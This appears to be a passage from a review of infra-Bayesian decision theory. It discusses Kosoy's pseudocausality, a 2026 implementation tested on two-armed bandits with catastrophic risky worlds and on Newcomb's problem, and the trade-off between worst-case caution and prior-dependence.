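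Kosoy described two ways to extend the theory to the original version, either by giving impossible branches infinitesimal probabilities or by making the agent sometimes act at random. Kosoy called both a little hacky and was unsure whether any repair was necessary. Pseudocausality may be a reasonable standard of fairness for a learner, because an agent that sees something its hypothesis ruled out should normally drop the hypothesis, whereas the transparent problem rewards the agent for keeping to it.

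### The 2026 implementation

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented a program that stores infradistributions, updates them with offsets and chooses the policy with the best worst case. It handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes. Because the update is linear, it creates no new vertices, so the program needs to store only the original ones. With a single a-measure, the program exactly matched an ordinary Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits, as expected.

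The main experiment also uses two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better but none for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents it is compared with start with a probability of either 99% or 1% that the world is risky. Some are greedy, always taking the action with the highest expected reward, and others use Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts on it.

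| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
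| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. The wrong prior is also extreme. The figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which the trapped arm causes a catastrophe 1% of the time. In such runs, a greedy Bayesian agent that knows which arm is better expects $0.7-10w$ from it, where $w$ is the probability of a risky world. It prefers the other arm, worth 0.3, when $w$ exceeds 4%. An agent that started with $w$ at 10% or 50% would therefore also have been cautious, at least at first, but the experiment didn't include one.

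In this version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds \$1 and the closed box holds \$10 or nothing. With a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$, taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11-10\alpha$, so taking one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested. But the program already contained the payoffs, the accuracy and the way the prediction depends on the policy, so the agent had nothing to learn and no set of possibilities to guard against. The result therefore confirms that evaluating whole policies gives the right answer here, but doesn't test whether an agent can discover a predictor from experience.

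The experiments show that a computer can represent and update these objects in very small problems. None of them compares the offset rule with separate Bayesian updates, a comparison that would have tested the theory's most distinctive part. Aryal and colleagues list large hypothesis classes and continuous states as open problems, and note that their agent's regret still grows linearly. They describe work on problems with several steps as partly under way.

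### How much pessimism to build in

Worst-case evaluation can lead to high regret in the safe worlds. The median regret there was 39.6, which corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The agent apparently learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trapped one.

Aryal and colleagues defend similar behaviour in another of their tests. One arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism chooses both probabilities afresh each time. Their agent always pulls the second arm, even after the first has done better for a long while, because an adversary could be using those rewards to lure it into switching. This is sound if there may be an adversary, but it ignores useful evidence if the probabilities merely drift. The Bayesian agents in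 this comparison are again a weak benchmark, because each is certain that both probabilities are fixed at particular endpoints of their ranges. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

Infra-Bayesianism doesn't require so much caution, because a modeller can combine ordinary weights with worst cases. An agent could give 99% weight to a safe world and 1% to a hypothesis that leaves open whether the world is safe. The better arm would then be worth at least $0.7-0.1=0.6$, and the agent would pull it. But it would also pull the trapped arm in the risky worlds, as the Bayesian agents with a 1% prior did. The weights bring back the dependence on a prior that the worst case was supposed to remove, and the modeller has to decide whether too much caution or pulling a trapped arm is the more acceptable error.
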